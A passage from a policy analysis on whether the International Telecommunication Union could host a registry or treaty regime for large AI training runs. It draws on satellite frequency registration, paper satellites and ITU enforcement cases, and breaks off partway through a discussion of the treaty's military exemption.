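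Another treaty cannot by itself give the ITU powers that its members have withheld, so any role for the ITU under such a treaty raises the mandate question again. Acting as depositary would probably cause little trouble, because the work is clerical. But if the ITU kept the register and checked its entries, some members would surely object that this was not telecommunication.

The *Tampere Convention* shows that the ITU can work under a treaty that is not its own. States adopted it in June 1998 to get telecommunication equipment into disaster areas faster. Import and licensing rules had often delayed relief workers' radios and satellite phones, and the parties agreed to reduce those barriers where possible. The UN Emergency Relief Coordinator runs the system and must seek help from other UN agencies, particularly the ITU, with tasks such as keeping an inventory of available assistance and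 working to reduce regulatory barriers.

The Tampere Convention did not require an amendment to the ITU Constitution. However, it calls for agencies' help only where that is consistent with their purposes, and emergency telecommunication plainly fits the ITU's. It also places little burden on governments, since no assistance can enter a country without its consent. Even so, the convention needed 30 states to join and did not enter into force until January 2005, six and a half years after its adoption. At that pace, an AI treaty adopted at the end of 2027 would take effect in mid-2034.

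### The registry for space assets

The ITU's other precedent is closer to the sample duty because it involves a register. A bank that finances a satellite wants a claim on it in case the borrower stops paying. On Earth, the local law where equipment is located normally determines whose claim comes first, but no such law covers equipment in space. The Space Protocol of 2012 would create an international registry in which earlier claims take priority over later ones. It belongs to the Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty on lending against mobile equipment. The depositary is the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law (UNIDROIT), an intergovernmental body.

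A registrar would run the registry around the clock. A supervisory authority would appoint and dismiss the registrar, make the rules and set the fees, according to ITU's *Supervisory Authority of the future international registration system for Space Assets*. In 2011 the ITU's Secretary-General urged the Council not to miss the chance to take on this role, and argued that the fees would cover the cost. The diplomatic conference that adopted the protocol in Berlin invited the ITU to consider becoming the supervisory authority.

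Council members then spent years asking about cost, liability and immunity, and whether the role fit the ITU's purposes. The 2014 Plenipotentiary Conference postponed the decision. Shortly before it met, SpaceNews described "near-unanimous vilification" of the protocol by large satellite operators, manufacturers, launch companies, insurers and financiers.

By 2017 the Council did not object in principle to the ITU taking the role, but it left the decision to the next Plenipotentiary Conference and recommended conditions, which ITU (2018) reprinted. The ITU's own treaties would prevail over the protocol, and the ITU could give up the role if the two conflicted. The ITU's term would be limited, for example to four years, without automatic renewal. The ITU would not run the registry or be responsible for the registrar's errors. UNIDROIT accepted these conditions but said the four years should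 start when the ITU began work, because the protocol might not be in force by 2022.

The 2018 conference did not settle the matter in the ITU's favour, despite what UNIDROIT described as strong support. The protocol has barely advanced since. UNIDROIT told a UN space meeting that, to enter into force, the protocol needs ten ratifications or accessions and a certificate from the supervisory authority that the registry is fully operational. UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Space Protocol* (2025) lists one contracting state, Paraguay, and four signatories: Burkina Faso, Germany, Saudi Arabia and Zimbabwe. Its *Implementación y estado del Protocolo Espacial* (2026) gives the same count for 5 March 2026, almost 14 years after the protocol opened for signature.

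The ITU's hesitation is probably not the main reason. The protocol had few ratifications and little industry support, and a preparatory commission could act as provisional supervisor in the meantime. The sister protocol on aircraft has done far better, with 87 contracting states, according to UNIDROIT (2026). Its diplomatic conference designated another UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, as supervisor. UNIDROIT is itself preparing to supervise a third registry, for mining, agricultural and construction equipment, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

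A UN agency can therefore supervise a register under someone else's treaty. But the ITU considered supervising the space registry for seven years without accepting the role, even though it would have imposed no obligations on ITU members and fees were supposed to cover the costs. An AI register would raise the same questions about liability and mandate, and the United States and China would be much more concerned about the answers. Negotiators who wanted the ITU would be wise to name a substitute. The Berlin conference provided for another body if the ITU declined, but in 2014 the preparatory commission still thought it premature to discuss alternatives.

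### The cleanest route and the least blocked

If the ITU is to run the system, amending the Constitution is the cleanest legal route. It would settle the mandate and establish who has to obey, and nobody could plausibly argue that a later conference had exceeded its powers. A separate treaty faces the fewest political obstacles, because a few governments could start negotiating without securing 120 votes or waiting for a WCIT or a conference in 2030.

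The constitutional route is legally clear because two-thirds of the delegations must formally agree to it, but this also means that 60 reluctant governments can block it. A separate treaty can proceed without them. It would lose the ITU's nearly universal membership, but for this duty the loss would be small at first, since few countries have developers that train above the threshold. Wider membership would matter more if developers began moving their training runs to countries outside the treaty. Both routes still depend on American and Chinese consent.

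Governments that wanted to move quickly and still use the ITU could conclude the treaty first, with a small secretariat of its own, and offer the register to the ITU later. The ITU Council meets every year, but it left the decision on the space registry to the Plenipotentiary Conference and would probably do the same here. In that case, the offer would go to the 2030 conference in India, where 90 votes would be enough to accept it, provided members agreed that the work fell within the ITU's purposes.

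## Could the radio frequency register be a model for registering AI systems?

The ITU never took on the registry for space assets, but it has kept another register for decades. The Master International Frequency Register (the Master Register) lists frequency assignments, which are governments' permissions for radio stations, on the ground or in orbit, to use particular frequencies under stated conditions. SATRC (2025), the council of South Asian telecommunication regulators, describes it as the definitive repository of such assignments. Even governments that trust each other very little send it technical details of their satellites years before launch. Their reasons for doing so would be relevant to anyone designing an international register of AI training runs.

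### From filing to cancellation

A satellite company cannot file directly with the ITU, so its government must file for it. Suppose Kenya files for a company that plans a broadband constellation in low orbit, in a frequency band where countries must coordinate. The provisions cited here are from the Radio Regulations as Overheid.nl published them after the 2019 radio conference. The 2023 conference amended parts of Articles 9 and 11, as the contents list of its Final Acts in ITU (2024) shows, but the main steps are the same.

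1. Advance filing. Kenya sends the Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU's radio staff, the satellites' frequencies, orbits and other technical details (No. 9.30). The Bureau publishes a general description (No. 9.1A). A seven-year clock starts on the day the Bureau receives the complete information.
2. Coordination. The Bureau identifies the governments whose services the satellites might disturb and publishes the full details, normally within four months (Nos. 9.36–9.38). Those governments have another four months to agree or to object with reasons. A government that doesn't reply gives up the right to complain about interference from the new satellites (No. 9.52C).
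3. Notification. Kenya asks the Bureau to record the frequencies, at most three years before the satellites start using them (No. 11.25).
4. Examination. The Bureau takes complete notices in order of arrival. It checks whether the frequencies fit the international frequency table and the other rules (No. 11.31), whether Kenya has completed coordination (No. 11.32) and, if not, how likely interference is (No. 11.32A).
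5. Recording. If the findings are favourable, the Bureau enters the assignment in the Master Register. If it expects interference, it returns the notice, but Kenya can insist (No. 11.41). The Bureau then records the assignment with the names of the countries at risk, and Kenya must immediately stop any harmful interference that the satellites cause to those countries' recorded assignments.
6. Bringing into use. Before the seven years run out, the company must keep one working satellite in one of the planned orbits for 90 days in a row, however many satellites Kenya filed for (Nos. 11.44 and 11.44C).
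7. Cancellation. The Bureau cancels assignments that nobody has brought into use in time. An operator that suspends a satellite's use normally has three years to resume it (No. 11.49).

Under Article 13, if reliable information suggests that a recorded satellite is not operating as notified, the Bureau must ask the government to explain. It waits three months for a reply, then sends two reminders a month apart. If there is still no reply, the Radio Regulations Board decides whether to cancel the entry (No. 13.6). Until the Board decides, the Bureau must treat the entry as valid when it examines other countries' filings.

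Registration gives Kenya "the right to international recognition" under Article 8. Other governments must take its entry into account when they assign their own frequencies, to avoid harmful interference. Even a later operator from a much more powerful country has to plan around Kenya's satellites, although Kenya does not own the frequency or the orbit. According to ITU's *Guidance for Notification for terrestrial services*, this recognition is the main objective of notifying a frequency. No. 11.2 also makes notification compulsory if a transmitter could disturb another country's services, but a government with a valuable satellite already has good reason to notify its frequencies.

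### A constellation of 1,000 satellites

The one-satellite test shows very little about whether an operator will deploy a constellation of thousands. The 2019 radio conference therefore adopted Resolution 35, which sets further deadlines for constellations in certain bands and services. According to ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*, operators must deploy 10 percent of the constellation within two years after the seven-year period ends, 50 percent within five years and all of it within seven.

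If the Bureau received a complete filing for 1,000 satellites on 1 January 2027, the deadlines would be:

| Deadline | Years after filing | Satellites in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2034 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 January 2036 | 9 | 100 |
| 1 January 2039 | 12 | 500 |
| 1 January 2041 | 14 | 1,000 |

Within 30 days of each deadline, the government must report what its operator has deployed, according to a Bureau circular (ITU). If the operator falls short, the government must reduce the total in its filing. At the first milestone after the seven years, the new total can be at most ten times the number of satellites deployed. The limit falls to twice the number deployed at the second milestone and to the number itself at the last. An operator with 60 satellites in 2036 would keep rights for 600. If it had 240 in 2039, it would keep rights for 480, and if it stopped at 430, it would keep rights for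 only 430 in 2041.

This is a sensible compromise. Cancelling the whole entry would punish an operator for a delayed rocket, and a single final deadline would let the operator block others for fourteen years. *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* (Zhang, 2022), a Bureau presentation, describes the aim as a balance between operational requirements, coordination and "spectrum warehousing", which means holding frequencies without using them.

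### Paper satellites

Because an early filing brings protection and costs little, governments have filed for satellites that nobody was ready to build. The industry calls these "paper satellites".

The most famous early case was Tonga, a country of about 100,000 people with no satellites. In 1987 Mats Nilson, an American who had looked into retiring there, began lobbying the king to file for orbital slots, positions above the equator where a satellite appears to stand still. The country claimed sixteen, almost 9 percent of the world's 180, according to *Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture*. A company called Tongasat became its exclusive agent for fifty years and planned to lease each slot for about $2 million a year. Tonga gave up most of the claims after protests from Intelsat, then an intergovernmental satellite operator, and others.

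Tonga still had to occupy the slots it wanted to keep. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reported that Tongasat had bought an ageing satellite, renamed it ESIAFI-1 and moved it to one of the slots. The satellite was meant to carry telephone and data services, but doubters suspected it was a placeholder to stop the ITU from taking the slot away.

Constellations greatly increased the number of satellites in filings. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in a project connected with E-Space, a company founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. In 2023 SpaceX filed for a network of 29,988 satellites through Tonga (Space Intel Report). A company can thus choose which government files for it, much as a shipowner can choose where to register a ship.

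Between 25 and 31 December 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites in 14 constellations, according to Chinascope's *China Submits Record 203,000 Satellite Applications to ITU*. Two of the constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, have 96,714 satellites each and make up more than 95 percent of the total. The institute behind them had registered in China only on 30 December and had no website, Cameron Hill noted in *Weekly Wrap* for the trade publication PolicyTracker. Rwanda's filing was larger, although the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) called these two the largest constellation filings on record.

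*The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (Grey, 2026) argues that the filing is too large to be a plan for near-term deployment, and the milestones support this. If Resolution 35 covers its frequency bands, CTC-1 alone needs about 9,700 satellites by the end of 2034 and 48,400 by the end of 2037. To get from the first milestone to the second, China would have to launch about 35 satellites a day for three years. ISS Tracker's *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites* interprets the filing as a way to secure options for later systems, and SpaceX applied to its own regulator for a million satellites a month later, so the filing isn't necessarily a fraud. But China needs only one satellite by the end of 2032 to keep those options, and until then other operators may have to coordinate with satellites that may never be launched.

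### The remedies

ITU members have tried several remedies. Since 1997 governments have had to supply "due diligence" information for many satellite networks, including who will build and launch the satellite and when. If they don't, the Bureau cancels the filing (No. 11.48). This requirement screens out projects that have no manufacturer or launch provider, but it does not require proof that the operator can pay for either.

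Members also charge for filings. If a government does not pay, the Bureau must cancel the entry, according to ITU's *Notification and recording of frequency assignments*. The fees recover costs and are too low to deter a serious speculator. The ITU expects 14.5 million Swiss francs a year from all satellite filings in its 2026–2027 budget (ITU (2025)). Even if China's December filings had brought in that whole sum, the fee would have been about 71 francs per satellite.

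Requiring a satellite to stay in place for 90 days makes it harder to use the same satellite for one slot after another. The milestones deal with oversized constellations, but only from the ninth year. ITU's *Radio Regulation Frequency Registration* lists the Bureau's announcement on 10 November 2026 of new publications confirming when satellite networks come into use, suspend operations and resume them. These publications should make it easier for competitors to challenge a doubtful entry.

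The remedies have made abuse slower and more expensive but haven't ended it. This is still a fairly good result, because the register's main function has survived. An inflated entry creates extra work for other operators but doesn't hide anything from them.

### Existing duties to register AI

Several governments have already required companies to report large AI models or the computing behind them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is a tenth of the illustrative threshold in the sample duty to register large training runs. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also, on its own initiative, designate models as posing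 systemic risk. It must publish a list of these models while protecting trade secrets. It can fine developers that break the rules up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, their safety test results and how they protected the finished model from theft. The order also covered the owners of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. China's internet regulator requires companies to file many generative AI services with it, along with a security assessment, before offering them to the public.

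Researchers have proposed broader registers. In 2024 Elliot McKernon, Gillian Hadfield and two colleagues called for national registries of frontier models that would record each model's size, architecture, training data and training computation. The same year, a group led by Girish Sastry and Lennart Heim suggested an international registry of AI chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how chips might keep records of the models they train, so that inspectors could later check a developer's account of a training run. Most of these proposals are designed for national regulators or a new treaty, and none depends on the ITU.

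### The procedure applied to AI

The table applies the ITU's procedure to AI and gives the main difficulty at each step.

| Step | Satellite network | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | A government, for its operator | The government of the country where the computing takes place | Developers could move to a lenient country |
| Advance filing | Frequencies and orbits, often years ahead | Site, start date and planned computation | Rivals would learn a developer's plans |
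| Coordination | With governments whose services may suffer | A notice to all members | Almost any country could claim to be affected |
| Examination | Frequency table and likely interference | Completeness of the filing, perhaps safety tests | Governments have not agreed which models are acceptable |
| Recording | Published entry with protection | Public summary and confidential file | The entry protects nobody |
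| Bringing into use | One satellite for 90 days within seven years | The run starts within a few months | Outsiders can't see it start |
| Cancellation | The frequencies become free for others | Filings for abandoned runs lapse | A released model may stay in use indefinitely |

The designer of an AI register would first have to decide what to register. Developers are the easiest unit because they are few and easy to identify and contact, but an entry for OpenAI would reveal nothing about its next model. Registering models would make it possible to track each one into deployment, but a developer can reasonably say that it doesn't have a model until training has finished, which is too late for advance notice. Developers also update their models constantly, so somebody would have to decide when an update counts as a new model.

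A training run suits advance notice better because the developer has to reserve chips and electricity before starting it. But developers train in stages, and a developer could stay below the threshold by declaring each stage as a separate run. The EU's rule partly avoids this by counting all the computation that went into a model.

A computing cluster is the easiest unit to check because it is physical, uses a lot of electricity and stays in one place, although it can serve customers without training anything. The best arrangement is probably to register large clusters permanently and file each large training run under the clusters it will use. Radio law similarly treats a station as a physical installation, with a separate assignment for each frequency it uses. Linking runs to clusters would also discourage developers from filing through a convenient government, because Tonga, for example,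 could not file for a data centre in Texas.

The ITU's timetable would be too slow for AI. The Bureau has four months to publish a satellite filing, and other governments then have four months to respond. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and working at 40 percent of capacity, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, so a developer could finish eight such runs in a row during those eight months. An AI register would need deadlines of days or weeks. It would also have to drop coordination as a condition for starting a run, because otherwise any member could delay any run.

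Filings would be harder to examine for AI than for radio. The Bureau can compare a frequency with a table that governments have negotiated over many conferences, without judging whether a satellite is useful or dangerous. For AI, clerks could check that a filing was complete and that the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration matched the declared computation. They could not rule that a model was safe enough unless governments first agreed on tests and limits. A register should therefore begin by recording runs and leave approval to somebody else.

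Satellite operators have to disclose technical details so that others can avoid interfering with them, but AI developers don't need such details from their competitors. The public part of an entry could list the developer, the country, the date and a broad range for the amount of computation. The exact amount, the training data, the architecture, the location of the finished model and any test results should be confidential. Even the date and size of a planned run would interest competitors, so the register might publish them only after training had started.

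Different entries should expire at different times. A filing for a training run could lapse if the run did not begin within, say, 90 days. A cluster's entry would last until its owner dismantled the cluster. The entry for a finished model should last as long as anyone uses the model, which could be indefinitely if the developer has published it for download.

### Why a developer would file

The analogy is weakest on motive. Satellite operators have a reason to register, because without an entry they have no claim to protection when a later satellite interferes with their signal. An AI developer needs no such protection, because a competitor's training run does not disturb its own. By registering, it would give up secrets and attract regulators' attention, and it would gain only a record of compliance. Unlike the ITU's register, which has too many entries, an AI register without benefits would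 probably have too few.

Missing entries would also be harder to find in an AI register. Radars and telescopes can track satellites, and an operator that suffers interference has good reason to look for the source. A training run takes place indoors and looks much like any other heavy use of the same chips. Electricity bills and chip sales might show that a cluster exists, but not what it is computing.

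Any benefit of registering has to appeal to governments as well as to developers. Within one country, the threat of fines, which the EU's law uses, may be enough to make developers register without a benefit. Between countries, a government would also have to report its own companies' most valuable projects to the others, and nobody can fine a government for leaving one out. Governments would also want exceptions for military projects, as they have in radio.

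Market access is probably the strongest benefit a register could offer. Members could agree that only registered models may be sold or used commercially on their territory. China's domestic filing system works roughly this way. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international version, in which a new organisation would certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries and could also deny those countries specialised chips. This would give even a reluctant government a reason to take part if the largest markets joined. But customers would lose access to unregistered models, exporters would complain of protectionism, and a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it only internally.

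Governments could enforce a register before training starts by having manufacturers and cloud companies supply very large quantities of chips only to registered clusters. A small group of governments could do this, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips. China and many developing countries would regard it as American export control under an international name, and China would have another reason to build its own supply. The rule would also recreate the problem of paper satellites, because a developer might register training runs it did not intend to carry out in order to secure chips. The register would then need its own milestones, for instance releasing the chips in stages as the developer used them.

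Protection from liability would be cheaper to offer. A national law could cap the damages a registered developer has to pay, or treat registration as evidence of reasonable care. People harmed by AI might then receive less compensation. The developer would also have less reason to prevent harm, unless the protection required outside testing or something else more demanding than a form. Making unregistered developers pay for all harm regardless of fault would avoid this problem, but it would be a penalty rather than a benefit. Either rule would matter mainly in countries where people can realistically sue AI companies.

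Members could also recognise one another's registrations, so that a developer that had filed and passed tests in one country would not have to do either again in the others. This benefit is the closest to the recognition that Article 8 gives a frequency, and it would save companies money without blocking anyone's trade. Mutual recognition would help little, however, until many countries required registration or testing. It would also encourage developers to register with the least demanding government, so members would need a common minimum standard and a way to refuse registrations they did not trust.

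For governments, the most natural benefit of registering is information about one another. The register could open part of its confidential files only to governments that had registered all their own large clusters. The United States and China might each accept some disclosure to learn what the other was training. But each would have to believe that the other's entries were complete, and their developers would fear that confidential files would reach foreign competitors. The two governments might prefer to exchange such information directly, without involving 192 other members and a secretariat.

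The ITU could keep the register under any of these arrangements, but it couldn't provide the benefit of being registered. A frequency entry has value because every ITU member has agreed, in the Radio Regulations, to respect it. An AI entry would depend for its value on customs officers, chip suppliers, courts or national regulators, and the governments that control them would have little reason to let a majority of ITU members set the terms.

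## What happens when a state breaks ITU rules?

A government that breaks the Radio Regulations can expect complaints from its neighbours, letters from ITU staff and eventually a public finding against it. The ITU can do little else. Most governments still follow most of the radio rules, and their reasons matter more for AI rules than the complaints procedure does.

### From complaint to conference

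A case of harmful interference can go through five stages:

1. Complaint. The government whose service suffers writes to the government it holds responsible and gives the technical details, where possible in a standard form. The other government must acknowledge the report, but this does not amount to admitting fault.
2. Help from the Radiocommunication Bureau. If the two can't settle the matter, the Bureau sends reminders, arranges meetings and may ask monitoring stations in other countries to look for the source.
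3. The Radio Regulations Board. The Board meets three times a year, usually for a week. It can find that a government has broken the rules and urge it to stop.
4. Publication. Under a resolution revised in 2022, the Board can put the case on a public web page if a government involved asks for this.
5. Referral. The Board reports unresolved problems to the next radio conference, which can clarify or change the rule.

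Nobody in this chain can inspect a transmitter without the government's consent, fine anyone or authorise trade measures. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and the World Trade Organization can allow a country that wins a case to raise tariffs on the loser. The Board can cancel unused entries in the Master Register. It did so with a Chinese satellite network in July 2026 after China failed to reply to the Bureau, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). But the Board has no general power to remove a network when its operator breaks the rules.

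Even proving who is at fault can be difficult, because the ITU relies on national monitoring stations. In ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026), a Bureau official said that an international monitoring campaign needs at least three stations monitoring at exactly the same times for three weeks. A 2021 campaign identified interference about 70 percent of the time.

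### Arbitration

Article 56 of the ITU Constitution offers a more formal way to settle disputes about what the ITU's treaties mean or how they apply. Governments may negotiate, use diplomatic channels or choose any other method they agree on. If they adopt none of these, either side can begin arbitration under Article 41 of the Convention. Each side has three months to appoint an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. The three arbitrators' decision is final and binding.

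A reluctant government can stall the case by failing to appoint its arbitrator. Under an optional protocol from 1992, either side can insist on arbitration, and the Secretary-General appoints an arbitrator for a government that fails to do so. The protocol applies only between governments that have joined it, and most have not.

No government is publicly known to have used either procedure. Even a binding award would depend on the losing state to carry it out, and the radio officials on both sides need each other's cooperation on many other frequencies. Negotiators who wanted arbitration for AI disputes would have to make it compulsory in the main treaty, because the governments most likely to need it would be the least likely to join an optional protocol.

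### Starlink in Iran

Iran first complained to the Board about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in March 2023. People in Iran were using terminals that the government had not authorised. The main rule is Resolution 22 of the radio conference, which the Board treats as binding, unlike most ITU resolutions. The government that filed for a satellite system must, as far as practicable, limit its use to terminals that the local government has authorised. If the local government can't stop unauthorised terminals, the filing government must cooperate "to the maximum extent possible".

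Norway had filed for the frequencies that Starlink used. In November 2025, Norway was unwilling to make Starlink switch off its terminals in Iran unless the rules explicitly required this, according to ITU's *Summary of decisions of the 100th meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025). The Board pointed out that Starlink had recently disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area, so it could evidently do the same in Iran. The Board ordered the publication of a web page on the case.

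By March 2026 the United States had also become a filing government for Starlink. It argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate and reading into the rules requirements that governments had never agreed to. The Board rejected this argument and found that Norway was breaking the rules. Iran had asked the Board to suspend Starlink's frequencies, but the Board concluded that it had no authority to do so. One member, E. Y. Fianko, said that the Board had exhausted its tools and had no enforcement mandate. The Board decided to include the problem in its report to the 2027 radio conference.

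In July the Board repeated its requests. Neither Norway nor the United States had replied, and the Board recorded no progress since March 2023, although it had discussed the case at eleven meetings in that time. A Bureau official mentioned news reports that Iran had been jamming Starlink on its own territory.

The Board's reading of Resolution 22 is more convincing, because an operator that can locate and disable a terminal has not cooperated as far as possible if it leaves the terminal on. But the American argument isn't frivolous, since some governments have proposed amending the resolution to specify what a filing government must do. The case also shows that some people will welcome a breach of the rules. The United States drew the Board's attention to protests in Iran and the Iranian government's internet shutdown, which had made the terminals valuable to Iranians.

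### Interference from Russia

France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden have all reported interference with satellites, according to Space Intel Report. In October 2025 the Bureau arranged meetings between Russia and both France and Sweden. The meetings established that Russian military installations were the source of the interference. The ground stations were not in the Master Register. Russia would not share details of them, but it offered to cooperate to reduce the effects.

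The Board declared in November 2025 that it could consider such cases despite the treaty's exemption for military radio. It again urged Russia to stop the interference immediately. The Bureau had already drafted a web page about the interference, but the Board withheld it because talks were under way. Withholding the page was a reasonable use of the little leverage the Board had, but interference with Swedish satellites continued, and by March 2026 the Bureau reported no significant change.

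Jamming of satellite navigation around the Baltic Sea is more dangerous, because aircraft and ships depend on those signals. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania complained jointly in 2025, according to ITU. In March 2026 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania reported that the interference had intensified, occurred daily and now reached ground level and mobile phone networks. It included spoofing, in which false signals make a receiver calculate the wrong position.

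Lithuania traced the interference it was receiving to the Kaliningrad region. At an online meeting on 12 March, Russia did not deny being the source. It said that it was protecting nuclear power stations and other infrastructure from threats that used satellite navigation, and that its military transmitters might be responsible. It added that a separate authority controlled the transmitters' power and timing, so the government would need three to six months of talks between ministries. The Board strongly urged Russia to end the interference at once. In July, Lithuania reported that the interference was continuing and that Russia had not answered its complaints.

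### Complaints that ended well

Other cases ended without any sanction. France traced interference with a Eutelsat satellite to Iraq, where somebody was sending their own transmissions through the satellite's unused capacity. Iraq did not reply to France's letters, but it acted, and the interference stopped on 27 February 2026. The Iraqi government presumably had little to gain from protecting whoever was responsible.

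Israel, which had more at stake, had been disrupting satellite navigation in neighbouring countries. After meetings with Jordan and Egypt in July 2025, it agreed to do so only against an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes. By November nobody had complained again. A government that is willing to negotiate can therefore restrict even a military practice.

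A dispute between Britain and China ended less clearly. Britain complained of interference with BBC shortwave broadcasts and blamed a source in China. China monitored the frequencies and found only the BBC's own signals. From 26 March 2026, British monitors detected no interference on the disputed frequency, and in July the Board thanked both governments for cooperating. The Board did not establish whether anyone in China had switched off a transmitter.

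### Why governments mostly keep the radio rules

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that governments sharing out the spectrum all want to avoid interference but disagree about which plan to adopt, because different plans favour different countries. Power helps decide which plan they adopt. Once a plan is in place, even governments that wanted another one usually do better by following it.

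The first table shows this with invented numbers. Country A prefers plan 1 and country B prefers plan 2. The first number in each cell is A's benefit and the second is B's.

| | B follows plan 1 | B follows plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A follows plan 1 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A follows plan 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If the treaty adopts plan 1, country B gets a payoff of 2 and may resent that country A gets 3. But if B switches to plan 2 on its own, the two countries' signals interfere with each other and B gets nothing. This is a coordination game, so the rule doesn't need enforcement.

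In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking the rule whatever the other does. Suppose two governments have agreed that their developers will not train models above a danger threshold:

| | B restrains its developers | B lets them continue |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains its developers | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A lets them continue | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. The same is true for B, so each has a reason to break the agreement, although both would be better off if both kept it.

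Krasner thought that some communication issues were not coordination games. Governments disagreed about whether broadcasting across borders required the receiving country's consent, and they never established effective common rules. Stronger states did what they wanted, and some weaker states jammed the signals. The Starlink dispute follows this pattern closely. The terminals don't interfere with American or Norwegian services, so neither government loses anything by leaving them on.

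The Baltic jamming fits neither table well. Russia believes it gains from jamming whatever its neighbours do, and they have no equivalent benefit to withhold. The radio rules work best when a government that causes interference also suffers from it, but in these cases the harm falls almost entirely on others.

### Which game the AI duties resemble

Some AI rules would resemble the first table. If every country reports AI incidents in the same format, each can compare its cases with other countries', and a government that uses a different format mainly isolates itself. A common identifier for AI agents would work similarly, because it is useful only if other networks can read it. Honest companies would have good reason to adopt it, but a fraudster who wanted an agent to pass for a human would not.

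The four sample duties are harder cases:

| Duty | Closest game | What outsiders could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Registering large training runs | Coordination on the form; a dilemma over disclosing secrets | A large data centre, but not what it computes |
| Reporting serious incidents | Coordination on the format; a dilemma over whether to report | Public harm, but rarely a near miss |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Coordination on test methods; a dilemma over access | A refusal, but not a model kept hidden |
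| Halting training or deployment above a danger threshold | Dilemma | A public release, but hardly any training |

For the first three duties, governments could agree on the technical half and still fail to agree on the half that matters most for safety. A shared form can even help a government delay. In the BBC dispute, China asked for technical details in the form the Radio Regulations prescribe. A Board member noted that Britain had already supplied a good deal of information, but on a different form.

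The less likely a breach is to be discovered, the larger the penalty must be to deter it. In the second table, breaking the agreement always brings a gain of 1. If others discover the breach with probability *p* and then impose a penalty *F*, keeping the agreement is the better choice only when *p* × *F* is greater than 1. A penalty of just over 1.1 is enough when the chance of discovery is 90 percent, but it must be more than 10 when the chance is 10 percent.

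Radio interference is much easier to detect than an AI training run because it reaches its victims, who can measure it. France located the source in Iraq from outside the country, and Lithuania did the same for interference from Kaliningrad. A training run sends out no comparable signal. But the Baltic case shows that detection alone is not enough. Everyone at the March meeting knew where the interference came from, so *p* was close to 1, but the ITU could add almost nothing to *F*.

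The second table may set the benefit of continuing alone too high for AI, because a government might fear that a dangerous model would harm its own population first. If that benefit falls from 4 to 2, each government prefers to stop if the other stops (3 against 2), but still prefers to continue if the other continues (1 against 0). This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side needs the threat of a penalty to keep the agreement, but each needs to be confident that the other has stopped. Inspection therefore matters more than punishment, though the ITU currently offers neither.

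### Reputation, national law and licences

Defenders of the ITU can reply that international sanctions are usually unnecessary. Governments license the operators, and national regulators can fine them or withdraw their licences. Officials also want a good reputation among the people they will meet at every radio conference. The Bureau official who presented the Starlink case in March 2026 said that in a typical case of unauthorised terminals, the operator risks losing money and damaging its reputation, its government wants to meet its commitments, and the two governments generally solve the problem without the Bureau's intervention.

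This explains much of the ordinary compliance with radio rules, and Iraq's response is consistent with it. It fails in the Starlink case because Norway and the United States, which can give SpaceX orders without the ITU's permission, don't want to use that power. The Board's public criticism has not persuaded them, probably because many of the people whose opinion they value sympathise with the Iranians who use the terminals.

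In the Baltic case, the Russian officials who deal with the ITU apparently do not control the transmitters. The ITU could face the same problem with AI if a communications ministry made the promises while another part of the government oversaw the developers.

National law can also protect the offender. Italian radio stations have long interfered with FM broadcasts in neighbouring countries, including France, Switzerland, Slovenia, Croatia and Malta. When Italy's regulator ordered changes, operators challenged the orders in court and won by questioning where the measurements came from. Italy then planned to pay stations to give up their licences voluntarily, with an initial budget of 20 million euros.

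The European Commission has meanwhile opened an infringement procedure against Italy, which could reach the EU's highest court and eventually lead to fines. This was counterproductive at first, as France reported that Italy had suspended their bilateral talks on FM radio because of the procedure. In July 2026 the Board complained of a glaring lack of progress and reminded Italy that the EU case did not release it from its ITU obligations. Italy has no military reason for the interference and is on good terms with its neighbours, so this is perhaps the most discouraging case for anyone who expects reputation alone to make states comply.

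The governments with the leading developers could still enforce an AI treaty through national licensing if they wanted to. The treaty would have to specify exactly what they must order a developer to do, when, and on what evidence. If it only required them to cooperate "to the maximum extent possible", a government could argue, as Norway did, that nothing explicitly required it to act.

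## What does the military exemption leave outside?

An AI treaty could specify exactly what a government must order its developers to do and still exempt the government's armed forces. The ITU's treaties have such an exemption for military radio in Article 48 of the ITU Constitution.

### Article 48, clause by clause

The article has three clauses, which delegates cite as Nos. 202 to 204:

- No. 202: states "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations".
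- No. 203: these installations must nevertheless, "so far as possible", follow the rules on helping in cases of distress, on preventing harmful interference, and on the types of emission and frequencies they use.
- No. 204: when they carry public correspondence, meaning traffic that anyone may send, or provide other services under the Regulations, they must "in general" follow the rules for those services.

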